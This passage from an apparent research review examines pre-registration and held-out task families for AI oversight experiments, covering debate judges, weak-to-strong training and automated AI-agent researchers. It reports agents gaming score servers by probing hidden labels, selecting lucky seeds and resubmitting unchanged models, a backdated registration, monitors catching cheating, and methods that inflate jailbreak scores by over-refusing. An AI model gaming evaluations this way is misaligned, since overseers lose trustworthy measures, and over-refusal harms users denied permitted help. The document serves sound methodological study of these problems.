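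A harder objection to answer is that researchers can run everything in private and then register what worked. Vaccaro replies that requiring researchers to disclose pilots makes lying riskier. It does, but a debate experiment can take an afternoon and leave no public trace. Thomas and colleagues offer a stronger safeguard, in which researchers register the experiment and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they can't have tried in secret. When they took analyses that gave a false result on one model and repeated them on the next, the false result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on another. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a result counted as false if a model chose one of two options at least 53 times in 100. A model answering at random would stay below that threshold about 69% of the time, close to the 73% they observed.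 The safeguard doesn't depend on those figures, though. Outsiders can achieve much the same thing without a change of model by naming the task families only after the team has frozen its protocol.

In 2023, the economist John Horton and colleagues doubted that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and publish one. A related objection is that sharing the code is enough, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro points out that the code reproduces only the published version, and that reviewers rarely have the time or money to try others.

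Horton and colleagues have a point when experiments are easy to rerun. If a team publishes a debate result with model judges on a public dataset, a sceptic can try 50 other prompts in a day, so registration adds less. But experiments with human judges are expensive to repeat, and once a family has been used for development, rerunning the experiment can't make it held-out again.

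## What have pre-registered studies of oversight found?

In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people who chatted with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know whether this would still happen if people knew very little that the model didn't. They registered two experiments on OSF in which people judged the answers of a model that was right 75% of the time.

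### Eight predictions about chatting with a model

Study 1 had 192 participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had earlier answered three of each participant's questions correctly and one incorrectly. Participants gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then gave new probabilities. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat, much as in double consultancy.

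Recchia and colleagues passed along the questioning techniques that had seemed to help in the earlier experiment. In effect, they tested those techniques on new questions, although MMLU also covers law and medicine.

They registered eight predictions. The before-and-after figures in this table are estimates from regression models, so they differ slightly from the raw averages.

| Registered prediction | Result | Held? |
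|---|---|---|
| H1: After the chat, people give the correct answer a higher probability | 52% before, 75% after | Yes |
| H2: After the chat, people are more accurate | 56% before, 69% after | Yes |
| H3: Assisted people are more accurate than the model alone | 71% against 75% (p = 0.007) | No |
| H4: People move towards the model's answer | 53% before, 81% after | Yes |
| H5: People move less towards it when it is wrong | 0.80 against 1.51 in log-odds (p = 0.02) | Yes |
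| H6: Reading both arguments adds to the rise in H1 | p = 0.38 | No |
| H7: Reading both arguments adds to the rise in H2 | p = 0.43 | No |
| H8: Reading both arguments widens the difference in H5 | p = 0.48 | No |

Four predictions held, but H1, H2 and H4 show little more than people listening to a model that was usually right. H5 matters more for oversight. A change of 1.51 in log-odds takes someone from 50% to 82%, while 0.80 takes them only to 69%, so people resisted wrong answers somewhat. However, the evidence for H5 is the weakest of the four. If none of the eight effects were real, eight independent tests would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive, and a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. GPT-3.5 also didn't always repeat its earlier mistakes, so some people may have moved less because it gave them the right answer during the chat.

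H3 clearly failed. In total, participants saw 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong and 576 that it had got right. They ended up right on 72 of the 192. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576, losing more correct answers than they gained. In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Those 40 cases show real oversight, but they make up only about a fifth of the model's 192 mistakes.

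A team that had left its baseline open could have reported only that people's accuracy rose by 13 points with the model's help.

### What does the "exploratory" label change?

On the questions the model got wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate than people who didn't (p < 0.001). This is the most encouraging result in Study 1, and it resembles what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges in open debate. But Recchia and colleagues hadn't pre-registered the comparison, so they labelled it exploratory.

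The label means the p-value overstates the evidence, since the researchers could have split the data in other ways. Even so, a p-value below 0.001 would remain significant after a standard correction for 50 comparisons, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

The effect of the arguments is less clear. They made people move less towards the model's answer overall, by 1.07 in log-odds instead of 1.60. H8, which predicted that arguments would help people tell when to follow the model, failed. The arguments most likely made people more sceptical rather than more discerning. General scepticism should also make people less accurate when the model is right, but the researchers found no such drop. However, people who had not read the arguments gave better-calibrated probabilities (p = 0.006).

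The exploratory result is therefore a good prediction to register for a new experiment. Recchia and colleagues' second study tested a different kind of help, so it didn't establish whether that result holds.

### Models that would not converge

The plan called for a mixed model for every prediction except H3. A mixed model here is a regression that gives each participant and each question its own baseline, and this one also adjusted for subject and for scores on reasoning tests. It was too complicated for data with only four questions per person. The model failed to converge on an answer for H2 and H7, and it gave a "singular fit" for H1 and H6, a warning that the data can't support all of the model's terms. The researchers also corrected and disclosed a logical error in how the plan grouped participants.

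They reported simpler models alongside the planned ones, and wherever both produced a result, the two led to the same conclusion about whether the prediction held. But H7, on whether arguments make people more accurate, has no result from its registered analysis. The simpler model doesn't account for the same people answering before and after the chat, so it is probably worse at detecting a change.

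Registration revealed this problem but couldn't solve it. Running the analysis on simulated data beforehand might have exposed it. For Study 2, Recchia and colleagues registered the conditions under which they would switch to a simpler model.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Study 2 gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also got research guidelines, a list of questions GPT-4 wrote that might help them check its answer.

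Recchia and colleagues registered only three main predictions this time, partly to reduce the risk of false positives. They predicted that the group with guidelines would get more questions right, assign higher final probabilities to the correct answers, and improve more from start to finish. None of the three predictions held. The guided group got 73% right and the other group 74% (p = 0.19). The spread of scores implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 1, so the study was large enough to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. A registered secondary analysis found that the guided group's probabilities improved slightly less (p = 0.01).

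The result may reflect poor guidelines, since experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's questions would help. In the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple protocols and settings they tested.

The researchers also made two unplanned changes partway through the experiment. After the first 67 people, they revised the instructions and began offering $15 for each correct answer to most of the questions. The guided group did worse on all three measures in the first wave, but not in the second. The researchers disclosed the changes and reported each wave separately, but nobody can tell whether the bonus removed the harm or the second wave, with only 39 people, was too small to show it.

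The finding that gave the paper its title, *Confirmation bias*, was exploratory too. After doing their own research, people became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers suspect that people looked mainly for support, but they may also have found web pages that were misleading in the same way as the model. Separating these explanations would have required a large group that researched the questions without seeing the model's answer. The study had only ten such people, in a group added after registration, and they got 73% right, about the same as everyone else.

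### Did people in the sandwiching experiment oversee the model?

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong (p = 0.013). The difference was larger in a second dataset from the same researchers (3.6 against 5.8). There was no reliable difference on QuALITY.

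Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who did this would beat the model without catching any of its mistakes through questioning:

lead over the model = k × (1 − m)

Here k is the share of questions the person knows, and m is the model's accuracy on those questions. Participants alone averaged 57.2% on questions with four options, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, k was about 0.43. Suppose the model was right on 77% of the questions they knew and 57% of the others, which fits its overall score of 65.6%. The strategy would then give a lead of k(1 − m) = 0.43 × 0.23, or 9.9 points, almost exactly the lead Bowman and colleagues reported.

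If a better model correctly answered 98% of the questions people know the answers to, the lead would shrink to 0.9 points. The strategy stops helping once people know nothing that the model doesn't.

This calculation shows only that the explanation could work. People may talk longer about harder questions and also get more of them wrong, which would produce the same pattern in the messages. The explanation also doesn't account for the equally large lead on QuALITY. The reanalysis was exploratory, and Study 1 wasn't a clean test of the explanation. Participants in that study started at 55% accuracy on two-option questions, so they knew only about 10% of the answers. The strategy could have given them a lead of only 2 or 3 points, and it can't explain why they finished 4 points behind.

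### Changes to a registered study of debate judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, report an experiment at Brown University in which the way a debater presented an argument could sway the verdicts of 369 human judges, whether or not the debater was right (p = 0.002). They had registered the study on OSF, and they published a list of departures from the plan.

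| | Registered plan | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Anyone who failed a comprehension or attention check, with no details of either | Excluded 2 people who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute |
| Bonus for a correct verdict | $1 | $0.50, to save money |
| Recruitment | 20 people, then 380 | Paused at 20, 80 and 160 people to check the quality of the data |
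| Hypotheses | Three | Kept the main one, split the second in two and dropped the third |
| Size of the effect | Odds ratio | Average change in percentage points |

The exclusions are the most important change, because 29 of the 31 came from a rule that wasn't in the registration, but this rule is unlikely to have created the main result. The plan called for 320 people to judge debates in which the team had altered one side's arguments. Of the 297 who remained, 174 chose the altered side. The result would still be significant if the missing 23 had split evenly (p ≈ 0.004), or even if only 4 of them had chosen the altered side.

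The additional pauses would have been a problem if the team had stopped once the result looked good, but it recruited all 400 people as planned. The new measure of effect size is easier to understand and doesn't change the p-value.

The dropped hypothesis was that people and AI models would differ as judges. Liu and colleagues had the data to test it but decided it was less central, partly because of their results. They had also chosen the debates partly by how model judges responded, which would have skewed the comparison. These are reasonable grounds, but readers know there was a third hypothesis only because it was registered.

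### When an AI agent runs the research

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes a series of studies that Anthropic's Claude, working as an AI agent, designed, ran, analysed and wrote up under Dong's direction. The studies tested a system in which one company's model and ordinary software check the work of another company's model. Every study that called a model had a registration that set out its hypotheses, budget, stopping rules and conditions for abandoning a hypothesis.

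Eight readings by the model auditor caught 30% of the short programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and flagged 16% of the correct programs. In scientific reports, software checks caught all 49 whose numbers disagreed with the underlying files, but none of the 25 in which someone had falsified the numbers consistently. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

The stopping rules led Dong to abandon five hypotheses. For the general programs, under the registration, performance would count as levelling off only if the eighth reading added less than one point. It added 1.9, so Dong doesn't claim that the auditor had reached its limit. On another set of programming tasks, faulty test text spoiled the first two runs. A clean third run confirmed five of the six surprising results from the second, but the registered criterion required all six, so Dong closed the study without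 reporting a figure.

Another registered criterion was too easy to pass. The auditor had missed 32 faults in programs with ambiguous specifications. After a model added a clarifying rule to each specification, the auditor correctly diagnosed 9 of them, and the registered 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. But the 9 successes came from only five programming problems, and a test that accounts for this clustering gives p = 0.06. Dong reports both results.

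The registration system also worked imperfectly. One registration was written a day after the analysis it covered, in a document that stated it had come first, and Dong later withdrew it. Two amendments were also late, one of them written after the pilot readings it was meant to govern. In a different study, the auditor read the wrong program 384 times. All the automated checks passed because they tested only whether every condition showed the same program.

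No human rated anything in these studies. The agent knew the hypotheses, wrote the rules for some of the ratings and then did part of the rating itself. The model that reviewed every report was also one of the auditors under test. It reliably recalculated the figures but was less reliable at judging what they meant.

### Does any study combine all the elements?

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes an experiment on AI critics that used software to hold the researchers to their plan. The software will not run if the protocol file differs from the registered version. One of the 15 planned combinations of software project and method failed repeatedly. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers recorded that they would count another failure as missing data, and they did so when it failed again. As a result, the paired comparisons left out the largest project and covered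 only four.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studies how models in training learn to fool an AI judge. Wang fixed a specification before each stage, recorded its hash, and tested predictions on three judges held out from the earlier stages. The study did not hold out task families. The test on the held-out judges was inconclusive. On another question, Wang rejected the verdict of a registered rule because the effect disappeared at a different registered threshold, but reported both the verdict and the reason for rejecting it.

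A limited search in December 2026 found no published study that combines a frozen oversight protocol, a registered failure criterion and task families chosen by outsiders. One may exist, because the search for further registered studies consisted of two queries on the preprint server arXiv and didn't cover study registries or the wider web.

Recchia and colleagues' Study 1 comes fairly close. It applied techniques from an earlier experiment to a new set of questions and tested predictions that could fail. But the researchers chose the subject areas themselves and predicted only the direction of each effect, not a minimum size. They picked subject areas in which GPT-3.5 scored about 75%. That criterion doesn't depend on how well the protocol works, so the choice probably didn't favour the protocol. The model, the participants and the number of answer options also differed from the earlier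 experiment, so the failure of H3 can't be attributed to the new subject areas alone.

Dong applied an existing auditing system to scientific work and pre-registered rules for abandoning hypotheses, but also chose the benchmarks. On scientific code, the auditor at first flagged 69% of the correct programs, often because a program did only one step of a larger problem. Dong then registered a second version with a reworded task. On the same programs, it flagged 36% of the correct ones, but the share of faulty programs it caught fell from 88% to 73%. Dong registered both versions, but the first result shaped the second version, so scientific code was no longer a held-out domain.

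## What happened when methods tuned on one domain were tried on others?

Few researchers have registered predictions about oversight protocols, but some have taken a training method that worked in one domain and tried it in another. Most of this work is on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weak supervisor's labels. The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong model that a method closes.

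### A different remedy for each setting

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran weak-to-strong experiments in three settings: 22 sets of language questions, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer). Simply training on the weak labels gave uneven results. With the largest students, PGR was often above 0.5 on language tasks but only about 0.1 on reward modelling. In chess, it ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size.

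The team found a different remedy for each setting. For language tasks, they changed the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the weak label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own best guess)

A larger α makes it easier for the student to keep a confident answer that its supervisor disagrees with. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The chess experiments used bootstrapping, in which a weak model trains a slightly stronger one, which trains the next, through two intermediate sizes. For reward modelling, the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing anyone's preferences. This step raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2.

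Bootstrapping helped in chess, but in preliminary experiments it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues plausibly attribute this to how PGR changed as the gap between supervisor and student grew. In chess PGR fell, so several small steps worked better than one big one. In the other two settings it rose or stayed about level, so there was little to gain from small steps.

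The new loss was also suited to the setting it was developed for. To turn the student's predictions into guesses, the team chose a cut-off that gave each label to half the examples in a batch. That makes sense for yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, but not for choosing among dozens of chess moves. The team concluded that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tuned its methods' settings on only 8 of its 22 language datasets, and its new loss improved results on most of the 22. EleutherAI later repeated the language experiments with open models, using a similar loss by default, and got a positive PGR (performance gap recovered) on all but four datasets. These results are good evidence that weak-to-strong training works on this kind of task, but not that it works on others.

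### Nine AI agents and a chat dataset

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the same problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. The agents invented methods, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. The weak supervisor model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student model had 4 billion.

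The researchers built three task families, each with some test questions similar to the training questions and others that were "out-of-distribution", meaning noticeably different.

| Task | Training and similar test questions | Out-of-distribution test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better chat response | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Say whether a mathematics solution is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025, a US school competition |
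| Say whether a program is right | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents developed their methods on chat. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods on it, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues held out mathematics and coding for the transfer test because agents had found ways to solve both without using the weak supervisor or the strong model's knowledge. The researchers had therefore watched agents work on these families before holding them out. This is a smaller problem than tuning the chat methods on them would have been, but it means the choice of development family depended on results from all three families.

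### Moving two methods to mathematics and code

For the transfer test, the researchers took two of the methods that the agents had developed on chat. They allowed themselves to retune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, but not to add or remove parts of a method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives the scores:

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
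|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best on chat | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best method kept nearly all of its PGR on mathematics and about half on code, where it still scored double the human-tuned baseline. The second method failed on code because it relied heavily on answers the strong model gave before any training, which were much worse on code than on mathematics.

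The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The score on held-out questions rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on chat, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

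The method corrects the weak supervisor's labels before training on them. It asks the untrained strong model which response is better, using several prompts, and estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on examples of that kind. It then combines the two using Bayes' rule:

P(answer is right | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | answer is right) × P(answer is right, according to the strong model)

Suppose the supervisor picks response A and is right 60% of the time on such pairs, but the strong model gives B an 80% chance of being better. The weights are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for B, so B now has a 0.32 / 0.44 = 73% chance of being better, and the label changes to B. If the strong model gives B only a 52% chance, the weights are 0.288 for A and 0.208 for B, and the label stays at A. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct the labels usefully.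 Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked badly, because they made the model reply with a single letter without reasoning first.

### How the test set became a validation set

Developers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a method and a test set to score the version they chose. Wen and colleagues hid the answers to the chat test questions, but they let the agents submit unlimited predictions and see the score each time. The agents used those scores to decide what to try next, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the test set was essentially a validation set. Including out-of-distribution questions didn't prevent this, because those questions contributed to the scores too.

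Some agents exploited the scores directly. One trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), used the copy with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also worked out hidden answers. Each question had only two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction at a time and see whether its PGR rose or fell. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

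Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around 10 over hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified hacked entries, but 0.97 is still not a clean test result, because even an agent that doesn't cheat selects partly for luck when it keeps whatever scores well. The scores on mathematics and code are lower but are better evidence.

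### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution test

On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and taught the student to choose that answer. For the coding task, the researchers had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the labels. An agent grouped the programs by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Agents also got the labels by writing tests and running the programs, without using the supervisor or the student.

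None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They had taken precautions, such as including equal numbers of right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that an agent couldn't guess a label from how hard the problem was.

Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on the out-of-distribution questions. The competition problems differed from the training problems, but the team had presumably collected and labelled the solutions in the same way. When several models attempt a hard problem, their most common answer may still usually be right.

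Wen and colleagues therefore recommend letting agents develop methods on several domains and datasets, then testing those methods on new datasets. Another mathematics competition with several sampled solutions per problem would probably have the same weakness, so the new dataset should come from other people and be built in a different way.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a more careful held-out design in August. Its agents looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). This tested training fixes, not oversight protocols, because no weak judge was supervising a stronger model. But researchers could use much of the same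 design to test debate.

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, optimizing for three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would score zero, though its ordinary average would be 60%. Agents submitted trained models rather than predictions and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't game the score by changing one answer at a time.

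The researchers also held out one benchmark per failure, which had to meet two criteria. It had to involve the same mechanism as the development benchmarks, because a model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that follows an instruction to lie, and a fix for one may not help with the other. It also had to come from a different distribution, such as another subject or fresh scenarios. The held-out benchmarks tested three kinds of generalization:

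| What was new | Example | Number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Power seeking in unseen games from a benchmark already used in development | 2 |
| Domain | Hallucination in a different dataset, about whether summaries match their sources | 6 |
| Format, along with domain | Malicious instructions hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools | 2 |

The same-mechanism criterion makes failures easier to interpret, but it also narrows what a success would show. For debate, it might mean holding out only tasks where the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. Success would show that debate helps with other hidden texts, but the test would leave out the closed tasks on which debate has often failed.

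Before training a model, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method, why it should work, what data it used and how it would run. The system froze this description before any result was available, and another model checked that it matched the code. This stopped agents from inventing a rationale after seeing the score. However, the descriptions didn't include a predicted score or a definition of failure, so they were only partial pre-registrations. There were also 1,601 of them, so whichever method won would have a sensible-looking description written in advance.

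The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, this would happen about once in 1,024 tries. The result shows that the improvements weren't confined to the development benchmarks, although beating an untrained model is a weak test.

On the development benchmarks, the agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures those researchers worked on. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers proposed their ideas without getting any scores back, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

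### Using the held-out scores to choose a method

For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods on the leaderboard and chose the one with the highest held-out score for further testing. They point out that choosing this way made the held-out benchmark a validation set. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns. Nobody had used Petri to select these methods, and they did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length.

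They also applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the held-out benchmarks remained. This tested whether the methods generalize to larger models, but not to new tasks, because the same benchmarks had helped to choose the methods.

For two failures, the researchers used Petri to audit methods from across the leaderboard. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

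| Rank on the development benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the development leaderboard did better in the audit than those at the bottom, but methods at the top did little better than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues had only four methods per failure, so they can't tell whether the benefit really levels off. The small models may also have had little room left to improve. Even so, the winner's lead in development poorly predicted how much safer it would be than a typical method.

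In another experiment, the researchers allowed agents to train only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel. On sycophancy, the winning novel method beat the ordinary winner on the development benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the novel method matched the ordinary winner in development and was much safer in the audit. Each comparison involved only one pair of methods, but the researchers could not have used the development results in either case to choose the method that did better in the audit.

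Petri was not always a held-out test. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is a development score because Sonnet 5 had been optimizing the Petri score for 60 hours.

### Tuning on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks had made the methods generalize. They gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other, where it did worse than no training.

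Three teams of eight agents each worked on one jailbreak benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the distance on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. Each team's winning method was also scored on three measures the team had not optimized, and its average change was within 0.03 of zero.

That average is hard to interpret because its three measures can move in opposite directions. According to a caption in the blog version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, one measure was the share of JailbreakBench's harmless requests that the model answered. A fix that made the model more cautious in general could raise the two jailbreak scores and lower this one, leaving the average near zero. For each team, one measure rose and two fell, so there was no consistent improvement.

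Methods could score better on jailbreak benchmarks by refusing too much. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 80% of the distance, compared with 29% for methods that passed. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on every held-out jailbreak benchmark, so adding more of them wouldn't expose the problem, but testing with harmless requests would.

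The agents in the main experiments cheated less successfully than those in the weak-to-strong study. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, 26 of them for resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor could have missed subtler cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

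### How far apart were the development and test tasks?

Whether two tasks shared a subject was a poor predictor of whether a method would transfer between them. The best weak-to-strong method kept nearly all its PGR when it was moved from chat to mathematics. A different method gained almost nothing on another model and dataset, even though the task was still chat preferences. A method tuned on one prompt-injection benchmark failed on two other prompt-injection benchmarks.

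The move to mathematics was also a smaller change than it sounds. The subject and the source of ground truth changed, but the student still chose between two labels and both models stayed the same. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, chess changed the format too. No one has shown that the agents' best method would work on a task without two fixed answers, or with a much larger student.

The two weak-to-strong failures happened mainly because the new settings lacked a feature that the methods relied on. Both the method that failed on code and the label-correcting method in the production trial needed good answers from the untrained strong model. In both cases, researchers could have measured the quality of those answers first and predicted trouble. But these explanations came after the results, and the transfer test covered only two methods on two new families, plus one production trial.

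### What does retuning do to a held-out claim?

Wen and colleagues' transfer rule allowed new settings but no new parts. This is sensible if the aim is to find useful ideas, since a good method can fail on a new dataset just because its learning rate is wrong. It's less suitable for showing that a method will work without an answer key. What success shows depends on how the team chose the new settings:

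| What the team may do on the new family | What success shows |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | The method works with its old settings |
| Choose settings without using correct answers | The method, including its way of choosing settings, can work where nobody has an answer key |
| Choose settings on separate questions with known answers | The method works if someone can first tune it on known answers |
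| Choose settings on the test questions themselves | At least one setting did well on these questions, perhaps by luck |

Wen and colleagues don't report how many settings they tried on mathematics and code, or which scores they used to choose among them. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 could therefore belong in any of the last three rows.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues got a PGR about 0.10 higher by tuning a single setting, the point at which training stops, on the correct answers instead of the weak labels. If retuning had a similar effect in Wen and colleagues' test, it couldn't explain the score of 0.94 on mathematics, where most of the human-tuned baselines scored around 0.2. It could explain a substantial part of the lead on code, where the method scored 0.47 and the best baseline about half that. But the researchers had also tuned the baselines by hand, so retuning may have raised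 the baselines' scores as well as the method's.

It can also be hard to distinguish a setting from a part of the method. One of the agents' methods chooses training examples by adding up four signals, three of which have adjustable weights. Setting a weight to zero removes that signal from the sum, although the code still contains it. A rule that allows retuning should therefore give a permitted range for each setting.

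A simple improvement would be to report two scores on the new family, one with the old settings and one after retuning. Suppose a method scores 0.30 with its old settings and 0.47 after retuning on known answers. The 0.30 is an estimate of how well the method works without retuning, and the other 0.17 depends on having those answers. The same applies to a debate protocol if the team adjusts the number of turns or the judge's prompt for each new family.

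## How much protection against overfitting do these designs give?

A method that works on one or two new task families may still fail on the next. A test's protection against overfitting depends mainly on the number of families, and much less on the number of questions in each.

Let p be the share of families on which a protocol fails. If a team tests K families, each an independent random draw, the protocol will succeed on all of them with probability (1 − p)^K. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this probability 5%:

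upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| Families tested, with no failures | The failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

A single failure in 20 families raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 14% to 22%. The specimen registration counts 10 successes out of 12 as an overall success, but even if those 12 families were a random draw, the protocol could be failing on up to 44% of all families.

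The formula doesn't include the number of questions. Asking more questions makes it clearer whether the protocol succeeded on each family, but five clear successes give the same 45% bound with 2,000 questions per family as with 200,000. The bound is somewhat tighter if the list of families is short, because the team then tests a large share of it. After 20 successes from a list of 40, the protocol could be failing on at most 4 of the 40 families, or 10%.

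### When the families aren't a random draw

The formula can be badly wrong if the team chooses the families. If half of the families on a list have automatic grading, and a protocol works on exactly those, its failure rate is 50%. But a team that tests 20 families with automatic grading because they are convenient will see no failures and calculate a bound of 14%.

The draws also have to be independent. If ten families are really five pairs of near-identical exams, the bound is 45%, not 26%.

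Knowing the whole list of environments in advance doesn't remove the need to test widely. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies how many samples an evaluator needs to estimate a model's performance in each of m known environments. If the environments have nothing in common, the number can grow in proportion to m. If they overlap enough that one set of questions is informative about all of them, it grows only with the logarithm of m. Two collections of long stories might overlap in this way, but stories and computer programs don't.

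It's much harder to show that a model never fails. Wu and colleagues prove that for some simple kinds of program, an evaluator who can only ask questions can't reliably distinguish a program that makes no errors from one that makes many, because the errors may all be in a small region nobody tested. For example, 1,000 tests have at most about a 25% chance of hitting a randomly placed block of 250 failures among a million possible inputs. Wu and colleagues expect the same limit to apply to neural networks.

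### More families or more questions?

Often a team wants to estimate a protocol's average gain, not how often it fails. The variance of that estimate has two parts:

variance = τ²/K + σ²/(Kn)

Here K is the number of families and n is the number of questions in each. The protocol's true gain varies across families with standard deviation τ, and its measured gain varies across questions within a family with standard deviation σ. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

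Realistic values are τ = 8 points and σ = 50 points. On a single question, debate scores 100 points more than the baseline, 100 points less, or the same, so σ is about 50 if debate and the baseline give different results on a quarter of the questions. For τ, disagreement resolution's lead over double consultancy on the three sets of exam questions discussed earlier was 15, 6 and −6 points. The standard deviation of those leads is about 10, though some of that is sampling noise.

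| Families | Questions per family | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |

Doubling the number of questions barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the number of families reduces it by more than a quarter. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over 20 families reduces it even further. With five families of 200 questions each, a team could reliably detect only average gains of about 11 points or more. With 20 families of 50, it could detect gains of about 7.

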